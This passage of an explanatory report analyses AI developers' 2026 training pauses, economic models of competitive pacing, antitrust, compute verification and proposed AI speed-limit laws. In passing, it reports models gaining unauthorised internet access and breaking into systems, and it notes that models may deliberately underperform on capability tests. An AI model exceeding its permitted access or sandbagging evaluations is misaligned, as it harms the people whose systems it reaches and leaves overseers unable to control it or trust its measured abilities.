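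| OpenAI, September | A model's unauthorised internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | Probably customer access | "A real competitive cost" | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Unauthorised behaviour | The planned October release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Not known | Google and Anthropic released new models |
| Next Claude model, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining, for at least six weeks | Other research and sales | "Substantial", but no figure | No matching delay from OpenAI that day |

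Anthropic's November delay is the clearest test of whether rivals follow. If no incident forced Anthropic to wait, a rival that also waited without being forced to by an incident would probably have been following Anthropic's example.

Google kept releasing models. Gemini 4 Neon came out on 18 November, the last of four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article more useful for its dates than its opinions. OpenAI had released a new flagship model the day before. In September Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI, which was the development that worried Amodei.

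But Neon came out 12 days before Amodei's announcement, so it was not a response to the announcement. Google could have read about the delay in Anthropic's prospectus, which appeared 23 days before Neon, but it had probably finished most of the work on the model by then. Neon's release shows that Google wasn't slowing its releases that autumn, but not that it sped up because Anthropic had slowed down.

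Reports of customers shifting their spending to Google are also weak evidence that restraint cost Anthropic money. Some rest on one day's data from one platform. Software developers often try a new model when it comes out and then go back to the old one. Customers who buy through a platform that offers many models can also switch more easily than a bank with Claude built into its software. Several weeks of spending data from different kinds of customers would be much better evidence.

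The training delay could not have caused a shift to Google in November, even a lasting one, because the delayed model would only have started pretraining that month and was still months from release. If Anthropic loses customers by waiting, the loss should appear when rivals release their next models and Anthropic's is not ready. The pause in general releases could have had an earlier effect, but Anthropic had just launched Fable 5.2.

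On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI called for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, but did not announce a matching delay. It said that developers were making important safety decisions without knowing whether others followed comparable standards. OpenAI did take a step of its own that day by publishing figures on its models' progress that it considered commercially sensitive.

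### Repair, restraint and ordinary delay

A company whose models may be breaking into other people's systems has to fix the problem even if it has no competitors, because it might face lawsuits, lose customers or damage its own computers. The pauses after the summer's incidents show that competition did not stop developers from acting on failures they could see. They are much weaker evidence that a developer would wait because of the risk of a rare catastrophe that has never happened.

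OpenAI's November statement makes its September pause sound more voluntary than it was. OpenAI said it had paused "to undertake safety and security work" and did not mention the model that had gained internet access. Resuming after 11 days may have been reasonable once it had made the repairs, but OpenAI had paused in response to a known failure.

Several developers also slowed down at about the same time because they had similar problems, so the timing doesn't show that one followed another. Evidence that restraint spreads would have to come from a developer that delayed work without an incident of its own, preferably after saying that a rival's example had persuaded it. The nearest example in 2026 is OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators after Anthropic did, but this did not require OpenAI to delay anything.

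Business reasons could also explain part of some delays. Anthropic expects all the capacity it is renting from SpaceX's AI business to be ready in December, so a training run that starts in January may have more chips than one that starts in November. There is no evidence that this was why Anthropic waited. But a company waiting for chips could use that time to improve security, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason came first.

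Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule, and Anthropic will decide when its security and alignment are good enough. Companies also choose which delays to announce. In September, Google disclosed security incidents from the previous May, but only after The Wall Street Journal made inquiries, according to KTVU. Google could also have delayed work without telling anyone. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

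The claimed disadvantages of holding back are just as hard to check. OpenAI held back a lot of work in August and still released Astra in September, in a quarter when Anthropic's growth slowed. This shows that a developer can pause part of its training for two weeks and remain competitive if it has a strong model nearly ready. But OpenAI might have gained even more by releasing Astra earlier, so the pause may still have put it at a disadvantage.

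Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be better evidence of unilateral restraint than the first six weeks, especially if Google and OpenAI had started training their next models by then and Anthropic had the chips available to train its own.

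## Could competitors slow down together?

Anthropic would lose much less by delaying its next model if Google and OpenAI waited too. Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 describe when companies that care only about their own profits would slow down together, and by how much.

### When two firms would pace themselves

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to improve their technology, from not at all to full speed. Each can see the other's progress. Safety, which could mean the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, improves at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. A disaster is possible only once either firm's technology rises above the safety level, and it would permanently end both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

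The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. Which approach can last depends largely on the hazard, the yearly risk of disaster once a firm is above the safety level. When the hazard is low, the firms race. When it is high, pacing can last but constant racing can't. At levels in between, either can last.

In the simplest case, the hazard stays the same however far the firms get ahead of safety. Suppose each firm's profits grow by 10% a year when both advance at full speed, safety improves at half that speed, and the firms discount future profits by 15% a year. If both pace themselves, profits grow by 5% a year without danger, so each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 years of its current profits. If both race, profits grow by 10% a year but face a yearly hazard *h* of ending, so each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + *h*). The two values are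 equal when *h* is 5%, and above that both firms would rather pace themselves. With a hazard of 8%, for example, racing is worth only 7.7 years of profits.

Firms that would both prefer to pace may still race. Suppose the 10% combines a 30% gain from a firm's own progress with a 20% loss from its rival's. Once the hazard passes 5%, pacing can last, because a firm that speeds up sets off a race that leaves both worse off. But racing can also last while the hazard is below 15%, because a firm that slows down alone falls behind and is no safer, since its rival's technology still endangers both. As in a stag hunt, each firm needs to believe that the other will slow down too.

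If the hazard is above 15%, a firm that is ahead does better by holding back for a while than by racing constantly, even without that belief and even if its rival never slows down. Pacing itself for two years means giving up one year of full-speed progress. This lowers its profits by about as much as two years of a 15% hazard would lower its chance of surviving to earn them.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety improved at 80% of full speed, one limit would fall from 5% to 2% and the other from 15% to 6%. But the firms can start cooperating too late. With *g* at half speed and a hazard of 8%, two equal firms that had already passed the safety level would do better to keep racing than to stop, unless safety could catch up in less than about 2.3 years.

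The experts whom Saeri and colleagues questioned put the chance of a catastrophe from competition at 16.6% over five years, or about 3.6% a year. In this example, that is too low for pacing to last. The comparison is rough, because the profit figures are invented and a catastrophe of the size those experts had in mind might not ruin the developers. Executives who cared about the victims as well as their profits would also pace themselves at a lower annual risk.

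### Progress that rivals can't see

Real developers see only part of what their rivals are doing. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this by adding a delay before a firm learns of its rival's progress. A firm can then speed up in secret and keep the lead it has built, even if its rival starts racing once it finds out.

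In the example, the formula implies that pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than about 3.1 years when the hazard is 8%, or one year when it is 6%. A lag of six weeks would hardly matter at either level. But the limit shrinks when the firms take more business from each other. If a firm's own progress raised its profits by 100% a year and its rival's progress lowered them by 90%, the limit at an 8% hazard would be only about seven months. These profit figures may be closer to the truth than the example's for an industry in which Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold in a year.

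Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag. This would work only if rivals, or someone who could act for them, learned what the evaluators saw. Amodei wants evaluators to be free to publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Those exceptions could easily cover an unreleased model's progress, which is what a rival would most need to know.

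### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan estimates how much a race speeds up AI development. Three developers each decide what share of their computing power to devote to capability research as they move from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. When they compete, each devotes 50%, the transition takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximises their combined earnings, each devotes 0.06%, the transition takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

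Waiting reduces the danger in Gan's model because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime and protects every later AI system. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the danger by the equivalent of about 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing developer needs a cut of about 8.3 points to accept the same delay. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which raises the required cut from 0.25 to 0.75 points. The other 7.5 points come from its fear of losing the market to a rival.

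One developer's restraint achieves little because the other two continue to create risk. If one developer cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If winning the market were worth less relative to what every surviving developer keeps, a little restraint by one developer would lead the others to speed up.

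These numbers depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, then set the strength of the competition so that racing developers would choose that share. The model calculates only the results under a common rule, and these change with the inputs. If the racing danger is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule allows twelve times as much research, and by Gan's formula the stretch lasts about 48 months. The rule then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If safety knowledge did not build up over time, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not require it.

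Nobody in the industry has proposed cutting capability research by a factor of 800. Gan also derives a rule that can delay arrival by at most 12 months, closer to the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for. This rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. On these assumptions, even a modest common rule would reduce the risk more than near-total restraint by one developer.

The two models differ on whether developers could keep a promise to slow down without a law. In Gan's model, each developer chooses its research share once, so nobody can retaliate against a cheat, and every developer would gain by breaking the promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms keep watching each other, and the threat of a race can keep them from breaking it. Real developers can watch each other a little, so a joint slowdown needs a way to catch cheating quickly or to punish it.

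Gan finds one other way to end the race. If every developer immediately published everything it learned about improving capability, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep secrets, and full publication would also give foreign rivals the findings.

### What helps rivals cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that a developer is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to do the same and gains a lot when everyone does. It also helps if the developer loses little by being careful alone, gains little by being careless while its rivals are careful, and expects to suffer if everybody is careless.

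The break-ins of summer 2026 made it much easier to imagine the harm that could follow if developers were all careless. When delays are short, a developer also loses less by being careful while others are not. Trust is probably the weakest of the five conditions, because developers know so little about one another's safety standards.

Rivals can build trust by starting with cooperation that demands little of them. Felstead suggests that they tell one another about accidents and near misses, exchange safety methods, and agree on technical standards. He also suggests an agreement to stop development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Of these measures, that agreement would do the most to slow a race, but it is also the kind that draws the most scrutiny under competition law.

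### Competition law

Anyone harmed by an illegal agreement to slow down could sue the developers for three times their losses. The authorities have reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, a pact that kept dirtier cars on the road.

Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law for an agreement to limit competition. An engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that companies may not defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar claim.

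Cooperation on safety carries less antitrust risk if it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan notes that under Justice Department guidance, the authorities weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and work on standards against the harm to competition. But Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating. In 2024, the two federal competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between rivals. Anthropic asked regulators that year to clarify what safety cooperation the law allows.

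The exemption that Amodei wants for safety talks is risky because companies that meet to discuss the pace of research could also discuss prices. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a government official to attend and by leaving prices and customers outside the exemption. A law that set the pace directly would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired. Rivals can also legally lobby together for such a law, even if it would reduce competition. Competition law is therefore a poor reason for developers not to campaign for a public rule, though it is a good reason not to sign a private pact.

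### Checking who has slowed down

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to check. Frontier training needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which a few companies make, and the buildings that house them use as much electricity as a city. A regulator could register the chips, inspect the buildings and limit the computing power used in any one training run.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which from outside looks like serving customers. Better methods also weaken a fixed limit on computing power. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, after three years a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start.

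Amodei prefers regulating what a model can do to capping the computing power that goes into it, according to Diario TI. This approach accounts for better methods that raise capability without more computing power, but it requires measuring capability in models that may recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using this measure to help pace progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. It takes little computing power to calculate and is hard for a model to fake, but it covers only models fresh from pretraining, so it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds.

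A waiting period is easier to check than a general promise to slow down, because an embedded evaluator could search the developer's computing records for use of a new model before the period ended. Distinguishing safety work from capability research would still be hard.

### China

A rule that binds only American companies leaves out their Chinese rivals. President Trump gave this as a reason for rejecting a slowdown in September, saying slowing down would endanger America's lead over China, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*.

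Amodei treats the lead as time that American companies can give up, and says it is rarely more than six to twelve months. If a new model doubled the speed of research, waiting 90 days to use it for research would delay its successor by about 45 days. After four generations, the American developers would have lost six months, which could be their whole lead. If a new model made research only 20% faster, they would lose two months over four generations. Epoch AI estimates that open models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only about four months, which suggests that the lead may be shorter than Amodei thinks.

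Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead over China by controlling chip exports and limiting Chinese companies' remote use of data centres elsewhere. Mowshowitz, who supports the same measures, lists three bills that Amodei backs: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. With fewer chips, Chinese developers would advance more slowly, and American ones could wait longer without being overtaken. But the controls may make China less willing to cooperate.

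The alternative is to slow China down by agreement. The United States and China could each limit training runs, register their chips and let the other side inspect data centres. Each would worry that the other had a secret data centre or smuggled chips, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model would lengthen the lag before cheating was noticed. The two firms in that model could also represent the two countries, which would have the same reason to slow down if they feared the disaster enough.

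The White House has started with a smaller step, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could build some trust, but neither country would learn from it how fast the other is developing AI.

### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Gan's summary, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to make sure the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

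The Accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Auditors check the controls, but the companies don't have to publish the findings, and a company that breaks its commitments faces no penalty. The Accord leaves legislation for later, saying "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Better controls could still make AI safer, but Gan's model suggests competition would cancel part of the gain. When he raises the share of computing power that every developer spends on safety from 5% to 25%, racing becomes less dangerous, so the developers race harder and put all their remaining computing power into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4%. Turning the Accord into law as it stands would make its controls binding but would not limit how fast each company could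 go.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei published what he called "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". It would apply only to frontier developers and has five parts:

- **Risk assessment.** A developer would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security.
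- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no values.

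Unlike the Accord, this outline limits the speed of development. The 60 to 90 day wait would cause little delay at first, but if a new model made research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would set its successor back by about 81 days. Because the delay grows as models speed up their own development, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker.

A developer could get around the rule by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the one before, so that none counted as much more capable. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the most recent one that had completed its wait.

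The pacing principle could slow development a lot or hardly at all, depending on where the agency set the thresholds. If it set them only after seeing what developers' next models could do, the developers would press for thresholds those models could pass. Setting them in advance is harder because nobody knows which dangerous ability will appear next.

Outsiders would do the checking, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. For a company that earns most of its money from new models, a blocked release could hurt far more than a $1 million fine. Developers would also stay liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed every rule. The federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further.

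The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the industry needs to stop, not slow down, and calls the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude once AI is building its own successors. Anthropic's waits would then add up to at most 12 weeks, and those under Amodei's proposed law to at most 12 to 18 months. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Courts could restrain those officials if the law let developers appeal and made regulators publish their reasons, though appeals would have to be quick if the model was dangerous.

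### A ceiling on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such a limit would not control the speed of development, so developers could still race to reach it, and the race would be most dangerous near the limit. But if everyone expected the limit to hold, developers would gain less by reaching it first, because rivals could catch up while the leader waited below it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller gap between winning and losing lets the leader take more care.

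The ceiling would need a measure of intelligence that works for systems cleverer than the people testing them, and nobody has one. A flexible limit is also easier to raise when a company is about to reach it. Altman had welcomed independent auditors and uniform federal safety requirements in September, so OpenAI would accept outside checks, but the ceiling would still need legal backing to stop a developer that ignored it. OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. If enforced, these would affect speed more directly than the ceiling.

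### What Congress had before it

Amodei's outline was not yet a bill. The strictest proposal before Congress came from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar responded to Amodei's essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." A ban would give every American developer the same limit, but like Altman and Brockman's ceiling, it depends on a workable definition of superintelligence. It also would not by itself slow the work that leads up to superintelligence.

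The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes in its account of the essay that the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Trump could veto a law that limits the speed of AI development, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
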